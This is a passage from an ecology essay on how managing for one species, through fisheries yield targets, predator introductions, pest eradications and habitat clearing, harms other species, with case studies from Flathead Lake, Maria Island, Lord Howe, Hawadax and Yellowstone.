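Changing water levels below the dams had already dried out kokanee eggs elsewhere in the river and along the lakeshore, and anglers often took half the adult fish in a year. But both dams were more than 35 years old, McDonald Creek was largely undisturbed, and the population had held up until the mid-1980s. It collapsed within about two years of the shrimp becoming abundant, as kokanee had in other lakes stocked with the shrimp. Here, unlike on the Kaibab, the timing and the comparison with other lakes clearly point to one main cause, the shrimp.

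The shrimp also harmed the kokanee by feeding lake trout, which eat kokanee. Lake trout had lived in Flathead Lake since 1905 without becoming common, partly because young ones found little to eat in deep water until the shrimp arrived. This is apparent competition, in which the shrimp fed the lake trout as the hares fed the foxes. Spencer and colleagues only suspected this effect in 1991, but *Long-term effects of a trophic cascade in a large lake ecosystem* (2011) confirms that lake trout stayed scarce until the shrimp became established. Flathead Beacon's *A ‘Story of Invasions’* (2013) reports that lake trout then overtook the native bull trout as the lake's top predator, and that native cutthroat trout also declined. Cutthroat were already at low densities in the early 1980s, according to The Montana Professor (2012), so the shrimp can't account for all of their loss.

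The managers had expected the shrimp to benefit the salmon as food, but that benefit turned out to be close to zero. The shrimp also harmed the salmon indirectly, through their effects on zooplankton and lake trout, and nothing offset this harm. Studies differ on whether the cascade reached the algae. Spencer and colleagues attributed a slight increase in algal growth to extra nutrients, whereas the 2011 study found that the cascade did reach the algae.

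It is less clear how much the eagles suffered. Researchers had put wing markers on 121 eagles from McDonald Creek, and sightings of these birds gave little support to newspaper suggestions that the eagles had moved to two reservoirs with growing kokanee populations. At least several hundred eagles still passed through each autumn but left quickly. Nobody measured whether more of them died on migration or over the winter. The kokanee were not native, so in one sense the eagles had only lost food that people had introduced earlier. But people had also removed most of the bison, elk and sea-run salmon that eagles once ate in the region. Kokanee had become a substitute for that prey, much as introduced rabbits had become food for Macquarie's skuas after the petrels disappeared.

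### The largest sustainable catch

The standard target in fisheries is maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can supply indefinitely, rather than an increase in the number of fish. Managers commonly calculate MSY for one stock at a time.

The simplest version starts from logistic growth. Let *B* be the weight of fish in the stock (its biomass), *K* the weight the stock would settle at without fishing, and *r* its growth rate when fish are scarce. In a year the stock adds

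*rB(1 − B/K)*

This is the surplus, and a fishery that takes exactly this much leaves the stock unchanged. The surplus is small when there are few fish to breed, and small again near *K*, where crowding nearly cancels growth. To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

*r − 2rB/K = 0, so B = K/2*

Putting *K/2* back into the first formula gives a surplus of *r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4*. The maximum catch therefore comes from a stock at half its unfished size.

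If the fishery takes a fraction *F* of the stock each year, the stock settles at *K(1 − F/r)*. With an unfished stock of one million tonnes and *r* = 0.4, the results are:

| Share caught each year | Fish left in the sea (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 750,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.2 (MSY) | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 250,000 | 75,000 |

The word "surplus" is misleading for small fish such as anchovy, sardine or herring. In an unfished stock, deaths balance births, and birds, seals and larger fish eat many of the fish that die. The formula gives the catch that the fishery can take without shrinking the stock further, but it has no term for the animals that would have eaten those fish.

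Suppose a seabird eats only this fish. When the stock is at its unfished size, each bird adds 0.15 young a year to the colony and 10% of the birds die, so the colony can grow by 5% a year until it runs out of nesting space. If breeding falls in proportion to the food, halving the stock cuts the number of young to 0.075 per bird. The colony then shrinks by 2.5% a year and loses half its birds in 27 years, even though the fishery meets its target. The population of a larger fish with the same birth and death rates would still grow by 1.25% a year if it got half its food elsewhere. The bird colony would also grow by 1.25% a year if the fishery caught 10% of the stock instead of 20%, which would reduce the catch by a quarter.

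Real predators may travel further for food, switch prey or find dense shoals even when the total stock is low. Fisheries scientists disagree mainly about how much these adjustments protect the predators.

### What the ecosystem models predict

In *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment* (2005), Carl Walters and colleagues tested the policy of fishing every species at its own maximum sustainable yield (MSY) rate. They used computer models of many ecosystems, fitted to long records of how the species in each had responded to fishing. In the models, the policy generally caused severe deterioration, particularly the loss of top predators. Large predatory fish are hurt both by the fleets that catch them and by the fleets that catch their food. The targets are also flawed, because each stock's maximum depends on how many predators and prey surround it,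 so managers who change all the stocks at once also change the maxima.

Smith, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Impacts of Fishing Low–Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems*, focused on the small fish and krill near the bottom of the food web. They used three types of model, so that the results would not depend on one set of assumptions, and applied them to five well-studied regions. These were the North Sea and the waters off Peru, South Africa, California and south-east Australia. For each region, they simulated fishing up to five prey groups, one at a time, at levels from no fishing to complete removal. They then compared how other species fared with and without fishing of that prey.

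In these models, fishing for maximum sustainable yield removed close to 60% of the prey, somewhat more than the logistic formula implies. Some species changed by more than 60% even when the fishery removed only a quarter of the prey. Most effects on seabirds and marine mammals were small, but more than half were harmful.

The effects also varied greatly from place to place. Fishing anchovy had large effects off Peru, where anchovy can make up 35% of the total weight of consumers in the ecosystem, while fishing sardine there had small ones. Sardine mattered more off South Africa. Fishing either species had little effect off California and south-east Australia. A prey species tended to matter more when it was very abundant or had many links in the food web, and less when similar species could take its place.

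Smith and colleagues estimated that halving the fishing rate would still yield about 80% of the maximum catch, with far less effect on other species. The logistic formula gives 75%. Boats would also spend much less time and fuel at sea, so profit could fall by less than the catch. The researchers did not think the models were precise enough to set a particular quota, but the general result held across all three types of model.

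### The case that predators cope

A year later a task force of 13 scientists, supported by the Lenfest Ocean Program, also recommended fishing prey species more lightly. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017) responded to both groups in *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?* Their co-authors included Walters, whose models had predicted the loss of top predators.

They first checked records for 50 pairs of a US predator and a prey species that made up at least a fifth of its diet, to see whether the predator's population grew faster in years with more of the prey. Only four pairs had a statistically significant positive relationship, when chance alone would produce one or two. Few of the predators were in long-term decline.

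This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In close to half the pairs, the margin of error was wide enough to include a strong effect. Some of the predators, such as humpback whales and sea lions, are legally protected and could have been recovering from past killing, which would hide a shortage of food. About 30 of the 50 pairs come from the Pacific coast, where Smith's models had already predicted that fishing sardine or anchovy would have little effect. The records are much less informative about Peru or South Africa.

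Hilborn and colleagues are more convincing on why the models might exaggerate. Stocks of small fish can vary a thousandfold without any fishing, and for five of the seven stocks they analysed, environmental changes or chance explained the number of young fish better than the number of parents did. Predators may also eat fish before they reach the size the fleet catches. Striped bass in Massachusetts ate Atlantic menhaden averaging 8.4 cm long, while the fishery caught menhaden averaging 28 cm. If fishing does not reduce the supply of young fish, it does not reduce the food available to a predator that eats only small ones.

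In simulations of six stocks, fishing did not affect small fish when the researchers assumed that the number of young did not depend on the number of parents. When they assumed it did, fish of every size declined in most of the stocks. Hilborn and colleagues accept that the first assumption must fail at some point, since a stock with no eggs produces no young, but they argue that few stocks fall low enough for the effect to show.

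The location of fish can matter more to seabirds than their total number, because birds with chicks can hunt only within reach of their nests. Penguins on Robben Island in South Africa declined mainly because the sardines moved rather than because sardine numbers fell. Fishing beside a colony can therefore do more harm than the totals suggest. On the US west coast, however, a model that allowed for natural swings and for where the fish were estimated that sardine fishing raised brown pelicans' chance of falling below half their natural number only from 4.5% to 5.3%.

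Fishing groups and companies paid for part of this research, so it needs close checking, but its main criticisms of the models are sound. Two members of the Lenfest task force had already made some of them. The models are good evidence that fishing for MSY can seriously harm predators, but not that it usually does. Harm is most likely where a predator depends on one prey species, eats fish of the same sizes that the fleet catches, and can't follow its prey elsewhere.

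Hilborn and colleagues also object that replacing small fish with farmed meat could do more damage on land than lighter fishing prevents at sea, because small fish are nutritious and have one of the lowest carbon footprints of any animal protein. The argument would be stronger if people ate more of the catch, but according to the Lenfest Ocean Program, 90% of it becomes feed for farmed fish, poultry and livestock, or nutritional supplements.

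### A menhaden quota that counts striped bass

One fishery's target takes a predator's needs into account. Menhaden are small, oily fish of the US Atlantic coast, and the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, a body of the coastal states, sets the quota. In 2020 it adopted limits based on a model of menhaden and the larger fish that eat them. The target is now the highest rate of menhaden fishing that still lets striped bass reach their own target number, provided that bass fishing also stays at its target rate. The commission chose striped bass because they were the predatory fish in the model most sensitive to a shortage of menhaden.

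In 2025, a new assessment lowered the estimate of how many menhaden die of natural causes, and therefore of how many there were. Fishing at the rule's target rate would have required cutting the quota by more than half. In October, the commission cut it by 20%, from 233,550 tonnes to 186,840 tonnes for 2026.

If striped bass have too little to eat as a result, that will be a trade-off rather than a side effect, because better forecasting had given the commission the estimate before it voted. The model behind the rule includes only fish as predators, however, so the rule protects ospreys and other birds that eat menhaden only if enough menhaden for striped bass is also enough for them. Hilborn's figures on size also raise doubt about how much the rule helps striped bass, since bass that eat mainly very young menhaden may gain little from a smaller catch of adults.

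### Who profits from the favoured species

People earn money or get sport from deer, kokanee and menhaden, but rarely from petrels. An eradication also ends, and once the last cat is dead, the agency can turn to the rats or the rabbits. A fishery is managed to produce a catch every year, so its pressure on the food web is meant to be permanent, and boats, processing plants and jobs come to depend on it. A manager who finds that the target is harming other species must then take income or sport away from people who can object.

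People who profit from one species may be harming others who profit from another. *A novel model of predator–prey interactions reveals the sensitivity of forage fish* calculates the best policy for a prey fish and its predator together, and finds that this policy would cost the predator's fishery more than 25% of its profits. Even a target that covers both species leaves one fleet worse off, and calculating total profit does not determine whether anyone should compensate that fleet.

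A side effect can also come to light because the harmed species has commercial value. Anglers' catches showed the kokanee collapse as clearly as counts of spawning fish did, whereas staff on Macquarie noticed the decline of southern giant petrels only because they had been counting nests for years. When the harmed species has paying supporters, they can also press managers to include it in the target. Striped bass, among the most popular sport fish on the Atlantic coast, are included in the menhaden rule. The rule does not include ospreys, which also eat menhaden but bring in no licence revenue.

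## Can rescuing one threatened species harm others?

Rare animals seldom bring in licence revenue, but laws, public money and sympathy often support them. An agency trying to prevent an extinction may also accept risks to other species that it would not accept to benefit hunters or anglers.

### Devils and penguins on Maria Island

The Tasmanian devil is a carnivorous marsupial weighing up to 12 kg. A contagious cancer, which spreads when devils bite each other, has cut its numbers by 80% since 1996, and by up to 95% in places, according to Scoleri's *Conservation introduction of top predator to an island triggers ecological cascades* (2023). In response, the Australian and Tasmanian governments built up an insurance population of healthy devils living away from the disease. In 2012 they began releasing some on Maria Island, a national park off Tasmania's east coast that had no devils. The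 island's population grew from 28 founders to more than 100 by 2016, according to Live Science's *Tasmanian devils wipe out colony of little penguins in major conservation backfire*.

Feral cats and brushtail possums, both introduced by people, were already preying on the island's short-tailed shearwaters. Scoleri tested whether devils would help the shearwaters by suppressing the cats and possums. Cat numbers almost halved, and the possums stopped visiting the shearwater colony when devils were numerous. ACAP's *Cats, possums and devils* reports that total predator activity at the colonies fell. A count of predator visits alone would have suggested that the birds were safer, but devils can dig birds out of their burrows, and they killed shearwaters more effectively than the cats or possums had. Within four years no shearwaters were left.

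Cats and possums did not decline at a mainland site where devils stayed scarce, which is good evidence that the devils suppressed them. The evidence on the shearwaters is a little weaker because their colonies were small, cats and possums were already eating the birds, and the surveys began in 2013, after the first devils had arrived. The devils may have eliminated colonies that were already vulnerable.

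The penguins were a larger loss. The BBC's *Tasmanian devils devastate penguin population on Australian island* reports that 3,000 pairs of little penguins bred on the island in 2012 and that none were left by 2021. The conservation group BirdLife Tasmania provided the figures, citing a government survey. Two counts can't rule out other causes, but the devils are the obvious explanation because they are skilled at digging out shearwaters, and the government has not disputed that explanation.

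A government report in 2011 had predicted a negative impact on the penguins and shearwaters. Conservationists also had an older example of an island refuge going wrong. In the 1920s they moved koalas to two islands in Victoria to protect them from hunters, and the koalas multiplied until they ran out of food in some areas, according to The Conversation's *Why move species to islands?*

Before the devils were released, the Tasmanian Conservation Trust's *Tasmanian Devil on Maria Island* objected that the agency had no proper plan for limiting the damage. The trust was particularly worried that fewer cats would mean more rats, which would eat the chicks of two threatened woodland birds. Scoleri instead detected fewer rats as devils increased. The trust had suggested first releasing devils that were sterilised or all of one sex, or fencing a few into part of the island. Either trial could still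 have shown, before the island had a hundred devils, whether they dig out penguins.

In September 2021 the environment minister told Tasmania's parliament that the danger to the penguins was "understood" and that officials had "factored in" the risk, according to the transcript in Woodruff's *Environment* (2021). On that account, the loss of the penguins was a trade-off. However, the BBC's quotation from the 2011 report does not give an expected number of penguin deaths. If officials expected the colony to shrink but not disappear, part of the loss was a side effect.

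Eric Woehler of BirdLife Tasmania argued in 2021 that removing the devils from Maria Island would not harm the devil as a species, but the government kept them there. Staff now hold the population at about 70, down from a peak of about 120, according to a tour operator quoted in Australian Wildlife Journeys' *Conserving the Tasmanian Devil on Maria Island with Ben Brown* (2026). That is still two and a half times the number released, so penguins that tried to return would face many of the same predators.

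The insurance population has had some success. Its animals are as genetically robust as wild devils, according to the University of Sydney's *Endangered Tasmanian devils insured against future threats* (2022). NRE Tas' *Save the Tasmanian Devil Program brings dream to reality* reports that staff released 33 of them into a depleted wild population in 2017, and that the wild population's genetic diversity then increased. But more than 37 zoos also hold insurance devils, and neither result shows how much Maria Island added to what the zoos provided. The loss of the penguins should be weighed against that added benefit, not against the survival of the whole species.

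### Petrels and woodhens on Lord Howe Island

Native species that recover after an introduced pest is killed can harm one another, even though killing a pest seems safer than introducing a predator. In 2019 a project eradicated the rats and mice on Lord Howe Island, which lies between Australia and New Zealand. O'Dwyer, Carlile and colleagues (2022), in *Changing fortunes of the Black-winged Petrel Pterodroma nigripennis*, measured how one of the island's burrowing seabirds responded.

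Before the eradication, the researchers' cameras showed that ship rats were a major cause of nest failure. Breeding success on Lord Howe was as low as 2.5% in 2017, compared with 47.5% on rodent-free Phillip Island. After the eradication, it rose to 67% in 2020 and was 50% in 2021. The evidence of cause is clearer here than in most of the cases so far, because the researchers filmed the rats responsible and saw breeding recover once they were gone.

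The Lord Howe woodhen, a predatory rail found nowhere else, also increased after the eradication, and little shearwaters competed with the petrels for burrows. O'Dwyer and colleagues warned that the petrels' early success might not last. The fall in breeding success from 67% to 50% is consistent with that warning, but two seasons are too few to establish a trend, and 50% is about the same as the petrels' rate on Phillip Island. Even if woodhens and shearwaters halved the 2021 rate, the petrels would still breed ten times as successfully as they did in 2017.

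It isn't obvious that anyone should try to prevent such a decline. Macquarie's skuas lost food when a pest disappeared, whereas Lord Howe's woodhens gained. Woodhens live on only one island, so their increase is a conservation success. A manager who wanted as many petrel chicks as possible would have a reason to cull woodhens, but one trying to restore the island's native wildlife would probably accept fewer chicks.

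### Cutting down trees for the sage-grouse

The greater sage-grouse nests on the ground in the sagebrush plains of western North America. Pinyon pine and juniper woodland has spread into the sagebrush, expanding as much as sixfold since the nineteenth century, according to the bird conservation group Audubon. Sage-grouse do not live among trees, which give ravens and other predators places to hide, so agencies and landowners cut the trees down.

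Removing juniper helps the grouse. *Reversing tree expansion in sagebrush steppe yields population-level benefit for imperiled grouse* compared an area where managers removed juniper with one where they did not, using data from before and after the removal. Grouse numbers generally rose and fell in the same years in both areas, but from 2013 population growth in the cleared area steadily improved relative to the other. Given this comparison, good weather is unlikely to explain the gain.

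The pinyon jay depends on the woodland, yet its numbers have fallen even as the woodland has spread. SageSTEP's *Pinyon jay decline has roots in pinyon-juniper removal* attributes this to changes in the quality of the habitat rather than its extent. Clearing could be one such change. Rising temperatures and water stress may be another, according to the US Forest Service (2021).

The US Geological Survey (USGS) modelled where jays live and how their numbers have changed. USGS's *Modeling songbird density-habitat relationships* explains that jays use young woodland where trees and sagebrush are mixed, and that most clearing for sage-grouse takes place in such woodland. USGS concluded that clearing woodland where jays live may reduce their populations. But Working Lands for Wildlife, a federal programme that supports such clearing, cites two papers which found that most of it had avoided key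 jay habitat.

Both findings could be true, because crews could avoid the places with the most jays and still do most of their cutting in the type of woodland jays use. The evidence of harm to jays is much weaker than the evidence of benefit to grouse, because a map of where jays live can't show whether they die or move when crews cut down the trees. Clearing is a plausible cause of some of the jay's decline, but this has not been established.

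### Does the umbrella cover everyone?

Many conservationists regard the sage-grouse as an umbrella species, meaning that protecting it is supposed to protect the other species that share its habitat. The idea is attractive because an agency can count and raise money for one bird while protecting hundreds of species. It works best when protection keeps out something that harms them all. Stopping an oil company from drilling where sagebrush meets woodland, for example, could help both grouse and jays. But cutting down the trees there replaces woodland with sagebrush, which gives grouse more habitat and leaves jays with less.

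Managing for an umbrella species can also fail other species in the same habitat. USGS's *Prioritizing conifer removal for multi-species outcomes* modelled tree clearing within priority areas for sage-grouse in eastern Utah and predicted the effects on six songbird species, some of sagebrush and some of woodland. Choosing sites to benefit only the Brewer's sparrow, a sagebrush bird, produced the worst predicted results for the other five, including the other sagebrush birds. Choosing sites to benefit three sagebrush species equally led to larger predicted populations of every species except the Brewer's sparrow.

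The result is only a forecast, and the single target species was a sparrow rather than the grouse. But it suggests that much of the harm would come from where crews cut trees, rather than from the cutting itself. An agency could therefore protect more species by cutting in different places, though the species it favours would do somewhat less well. The US Bureau of Land Management wrote in *Two of a kind* (2024) that successful conservation requires thinking about how protecting one species may affect another.

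### The louse that lived on condors

In 1982 fewer than 30 California condors remained in the wild. The US government captured the last of them in 1987 for captive breeding, and there are now more than 300 condors in the wild and about 200 in captivity. Lymbery and Smit (2023) report in *Conservation of parasites* that the rescue cost about US$115 million over 35 years and led to the extinction of one species of louse.

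The louse *Colpocephalum californici* lived only on California condors. High Country News' *Even pests have a purpose* reports that keepers dusted the captured birds with the insecticide carbaryl, and that the louse was not known to harm its host. Because every California condor was in captivity, a treatment that killed all the lice on these birds would have made the louse extinct.

It is not certain that the treatment wiped out the condor louse. Rózsa and Vas (2014), in *Co-extinct and critically co-endangered species of parasitic lice, and conservation-induced extinction*, wrote that it was "probably" the cause. Recently Extinct Species' *Colpocephalum californici* records lice on two condors but notes that nobody knows whether they belonged to this species. If they did not, the louse may have died out in the 1970s, when there were too few condors for lice to spread easily between them.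 The treatment is still the most likely explanation, but nobody can now examine the lice it killed.

Some reported extinctions of lice have turned out to be wrong or unproven. For years the best-known example was a louse that reportedly died out when people bred black-footed ferrets in captivity, but Rózsa and Vas point out that nobody had confirmed it was a separate species. Biologists also believed that two louse species had disappeared with the passenger pigeon, but one was living on another pigeon species, and the other was a misidentified louse that still exists. Rózsa and Vas count two to four louse species that conservation work did eliminate, including one that vanished when conservationists moved its host, the little spotted kiwi, to islands without predators.

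### Whose losses count?

Harm to another species counts against a rescue only if that species matters. Many conservationists would say that 3,000 pairs of penguins matter less than the survival of the Tasmanian devil, and that a louse hardly matters.

The usual argument for the first judgement is that species should be ranked by their risk of extinction. Little penguins and short-tailed shearwaters breed in many other places, so both species can survive the loss of their colonies on one island. Birds from elsewhere might recolonise the island if the devils left, whereas the devil's extinction would be permanent. Ranking by risk also stops agencies from spending everything on the public's favourite animals, and helps managers with small budgets decide where to start.

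But a rule that always puts the rarer species first doesn't account for how much each species gains or loses. Suppose Maria Island's devils reduced their species' chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. Some people would give up 3,000 pairs of penguins for that. Few would if the chance fell only to 4.99% because zoos already held enough devils. The rule would lead to the same choice in both cases.

Judging harm only by extinction risk also undervalues common animals. Because they are numerous, they play a large part in how an ecosystem functions. Burrowing seabirds, for example, carry nutrients from the sea to the land. If every agency treats its own colony as expendable because others exist, a common species can become rare through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. People who care about individual animals will also see the deaths of the penguins that the devils killed as a harm,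 whether or not the species is in danger.

A strict ranking of species by extinction risk should have put the condor louse, a parasite, near the top. It could not outlive the condor and could disappear sooner, since lice need hosts that meet often enough to pass them on. People who dismiss both the penguins and the louse are therefore judging the penguins by rarity but the louse by a preference for large, attractive animals.

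Lymbery and Smit distinguish two meanings of intrinsic value that help explain the disagreement. In the first, people confer value on a species, so they can reasonably value condors more than lice. In the second, a species has value because of its evolutionary history and potential, whatever people think of it, so the louse had as much value as the condor. They argue that values of the second kind can't be ranked, and they recommend treating an endangered host and its parasites as one threatened community. But that gives a vet little guidance when a parasite might kill one of the last 30 birds. They also discuss a global plan for parasite conservation, which excludes parasites that threaten their wild hosts unless people can keep the parasites alive elsewhere.

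Parasites may also be useful to the host. Lymbery and Smit describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug to reduce worm infections in wild mice. Other gut parasites increased, including a group linked to lower weight and survival. This resembles competitor release within a single animal. In Mongabay's *The unknown role of coextinctions in the current extinction crisis* (2009), the biologist Rob Dunn suggests that condors, too, may have lost a specialist parasite and gained generalists. If so, the treatment helped the condors less than it seemed to, though Dunn did not show that the newer parasites are worse for them.

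The extinction of the louse was a real loss, but a small one compared with losing the condor, and keepers with fewer than 30 birds had good reason to be cautious. They might have been able to save both. Scientists had known about the louse since 1963, and Rózsa and Vas say that laboratory cultures of lice are fairly cheap and easy to maintain, although they knew of no attempt to conserve a louse.

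Some conservation workers now look for parasites before losing them. *A critically co-endangered feather louse Forficuloecus pezopori n. sp* (Martin, Keatley and colleagues, 2024) describes a new species found during efforts to save the western ground parrot, a rare Australian bird. Vets treating these parrots can now decide whether to keep some of the lice alive before using an insecticide.

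## How common are these side effects, and can they be undone?

Ecologists write about Macquarie Island and Flathead Lake because something went badly wrong there. Islands where the rats die and the birds come back as planned get much less attention. To learn how often single-species projects harm other species, researchers have to count the ordinary projects too.

### Gains and losses on islands

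The most useful count covers the removal of introduced mammals from islands. Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to identify lasting changes in native animals. They found that 251 eradications on 181 islands had benefited 596 populations of 236 species. Eradications had harmed only eight populations of seven species, on six islands, and the researchers expected four of those eight to recover fully with more time.

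Gains therefore outnumber losses by about 75 to 1, but that ratio is too favourable. People reintroduced 215 of the gaining populations after the mammals were gone. Many others were new arrivals, which could only count as gains because a species can't decline on an island where it is absent. A fairer comparison uses only populations that already lived on the islands. These had 192 gains and eight losses, a ratio of 24 to 1, so losses made up 4% of their recorded changes.

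The count also omits several kinds of harm. It covers only animals, so it would not include the plants that rabbits ate on Macquarie. It excludes deaths from which a population soon recovered, such as those of 320 gulls that ate bait or poisoned rats on Hawadax Island in Alaska. It can also omit temporary declines. Cook's petrel, for example, is one of four species that moved to a lower category of extinction risk after eradications, but it raised far fewer chicks on Little Barrier Island in the years between the removal of cats and the removal of rats.

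A larger and newer count provides less information about side effects. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands up to 2019. It reports a success rate of 88%, but success means only that the target animal was gone. The rate also excludes 167 cases in which the animals later returned, and it drops to 78% if those are counted as failures. Mice, the target on Marion Island, were harder to remove than most animals, with a success rate of 73%.

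Mesopredator release could be common and lasting harm to native animals rare, because rats can multiply after people remove cats and still do less harm than the cats did. Nearly all the studies in Ritchie and Johnson's review fitted mesopredator release, and a University of Wyoming press release, *New study questions effects of reintroducing top predators* (2019), reports that smaller predators consistently increased after people removed invasive top predators. Both findings are about whether smaller predators increased, whereas Jones's team, which found a low rate of loss, looked at whether native animals ended up worse off.

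Neither island count covers fisheries, game management or the repeated culling of predators on the mainland. These activities put pressure on the food web year after year, so the island figures are a poor guide to how often they cause harm.

### Why the record may mislead

Few projects monitor much beyond whether the target species is gone, according to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* (Pascoe, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Jones's team found only 22 studies, covering 63 species, that documented specific responses to an eradication, and very few of those gave numbers. By then people had attempted eradications on more than 700 islands, so the team had no recorded outcome for native animals on most of those islands.

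Poor monitoring hides gains as well. Jones and colleagues judged that 107 highly threatened species had probably benefited from eradications, but had direct evidence for only 21. Still, staff are more likely to count the petrels they hoped to save than a beetle nobody expected to lose, so the record probably misses a larger share of the losses than of the gains.

Harm can also appear after monitoring ends. After rats were removed from Hawadax Island, most of the measured effects on shore animals and algae appeared between the fifth and eleventh years. Those changes were welcome, but harmful ones can take just as long to appear.

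Spatz and colleagues say that people underreport failed eradications and that much of the evidence is in reports that are hard to obtain. They mean failures to remove the target species, but an agency that killed more gulls than it expected has a similar reason not to publish. Several of Jones's co-authors worked for Island Conservation, which carries out eradications. That doesn't make their count wrong, but independent monitoring would be more convincing.

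The record is also skewed toward New Zealand. RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, reports that half of the 596 populations that gained were there. New Zealand has long experience with eradications, so its results may be better than a less experienced agency would get.

Other biases make side effects look more common than they are. People cite dramatic cases more often, and they can keep repeating a good story despite weak evidence, as they did with the claim that the Kaibab had 100,000 deer. People also tend to blame a management action for whatever follows it, because the action has a known date and a responsible agency. Other possible causes, such as the declining effectiveness of the virus on Macquarie and the departure of livestock from the Kaibab, were easier to overlook.

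These two biases mainly affect the famous cases, while the gaps in monitoring and publication mainly affect Jones's count. For mammal eradications on islands, the true share of losses is therefore probably higher than 4% but much lower than the famous cases suggest, and nobody has the data for a more exact estimate.

### When removing the cause is not enough

Managers who discover a side effect can stop the cull or bring back the animal they removed, but this may not repair the damage. Ecosystems can show hysteresis, which means that they do not retrace the path by which they changed when the cause is reversed. Restoring the old state may require much better conditions than those under which it collapsed.

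Hysteresis can occur when a community has more than one stable state. Such a community returns to the same state after a small disturbance but may shift to a different one after a large disturbance (Beisner et al., 2003).

Consider an invented stream where willows cover a share *W* of the banks. They spread at a rate *g*, and elk eat them at a rate *h*:

*dW/dt = gW(1 − W) − hW*

Growth balances browsing when *W = 1 − h/g*. Beavers eat willow and build dams with it, so suppose they stay only while willows cover at least half of the banks. Their dams keep the soil wet, which gives the willows a growth rate of 1. Without dams the rate is 0.4. If browsing slowly increases and then slowly decreases, the willows settle at these levels:

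| Browsing rate | Willow cover while browsing increases | Willow cover while browsing decreases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 60% | Almost none |
| 0.6 | Almost none | Almost none |

The beavers leave when browsing passes 0.5, and the willows then collapse. Cutting browsing back to 0.4 doesn't reverse the collapse, even though willows covered 60% of the banks at that level before. The beavers return only when browsing falls below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the state of the stream depends on its history as well as on the number of elk.

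### The shore of Hawadax Island

On Hawadax, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, removing two invasive predators reversed much of the damage they had caused. Norway rats probably arrived when a Japanese ship ran aground in the 1780s, and fur traders later introduced Arctic foxes. Together they eliminated most of the island's breeding birds. Wildlife staff eradicated the foxes in 1984 and the rats in 2008.

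The rats had also changed the shore. On Aleutian islands without rats, gulls and oystercatchers eat the snails and limpets that graze on seaweed. Where rats kill the birds, the grazers multiply and the seaweed declines. The path from rats to seaweed has three negative links, so by the sign rule, removing the rats should increase the seaweed.

Kurle, Zilliacus and colleagues tested this prediction in *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery of island rocky intertidal community structure* (2021). They knew what a recovered shore should look like from an earlier survey of islands with and without rats. They counted birds along the beaches and photographed plots on the rocks before the eradication, and again five and eleven years later.

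| Hawadax Island | 2008 | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oystercatchers per km of beach | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Gulls per km of beach | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Snails per square metre | 360 | 191 | 31 |
| Rock covered by fleshy seaweed | 25.5% | 26.1% | 38.0% |

After five years the birds had increased, but seaweed had not, and the fall in snails could have been due to chance. By the eleventh year, 7 of the 13 groups of shore life had changed significantly in the way the researchers predicted. Barnacles and tunicates (sea squirts) had not, perhaps because the birds eat few or none of them.

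The bird numbers are small, with active oystercatcher nests rising only from one to five. Jones and colleagues cite a tenfold increase in the island's gulls within a year of the eradication, far more than Kurle's beach counts show, so it is unclear how much the gulls recovered.

Kurle's team also did not survey an island with rats over the same years, so something other than the rats' removal could have changed the shore. They considered a marine heatwave that began in 2013, but seaweed increased on Hawadax while it declined elsewhere in Alaska during the heatwave. The removal of the rats is the most likely cause because the results match the earlier survey.

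Hawadax probably recovered without further help because its rocks had not changed and birds could fly in from other islands. Macquarie's tussock grass also grew back quickly once the rabbits were gone. Other effects of rats last longer. Seabirds fertilise islands with droppings rich in a heavy form of nitrogen, which passes into plants and then into the animals that eat them. Pascoe's team measured this nitrogen in soil, plants and spiders on eight New Zealand islands. Levels on islands cleared of rodents 7 to 32 years earlier were generally higher than on islands with rats, but still lower than on islands that rodents had never reached.

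An earlier study had predicted full recovery in 28 to 39 years, depending on what was measured. The cleared islands have only just entered that range, so the prediction could still be right. But levels were no higher on islands that had been free of rodents for longer, which suggests recovery started quickly and then stalled. Seabirds tend to return to the colony where they hatched, so they can be slow to settle on an empty island even when it is safe.

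### Wolves and willows in Yellowstone

By the 1920s, predator control had eliminated the wolves in Yellowstone National Park, in the western United States. Elk then ate the willows along small streams in the north of the park, and by the 1940s the beavers had disappeared. Without beaver dams, the streams cut deeper into their beds and the groundwater sank below the willows' roots. The government reintroduced wolves in 1995 and 1996. Cougars and grizzly bears were recovering on their own, and elk numbers fell.

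Tom Hobbs, David Cooper and their colleagues began an experiment in 2001 to see whether the willows would recover. Colorado State University's *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems, 20-year study finds* (2024) describes how they fenced eight plots to keep out browsing animals. They built imitation beaver dams in some fenced plots and some unfenced ones, and left other plots alone, so they could separate the effects of browsing and water.

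Willows with both a fence and a dam grew more than three times as tall as those in the untouched plots. The interim report *Understanding controls on state-transition of riparian willow ecosystems on Yellowstone's northern range* (Cooper and Hobbs, 2017) gives the growth over 17 years as more than 500 cm with both and 60 cm with neither. Cooper told The Wildlife Society that fences alone helped much less than expected because the plants still lacked water. These willows are therefore harder to restore than those on the invented stream, where ending all browsing would eventually bring the willows and beavers back.

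Browsing had not stopped in the unfenced plots either. Bison increased as elk declined, and bison are so large that wolves seldom kill them. *Bite‐DNA Shows Substantial Browsing on Willows (Salix spp.) by North American Bison* (2026) provides genetic evidence that bison eat a substantial amount of the park's willow.

The experiment is strong evidence that both water and browsing limit the willows. It can't show how much the wolves helped, because wolves were in the park throughout and no plot shows how the willows would have grown without them.

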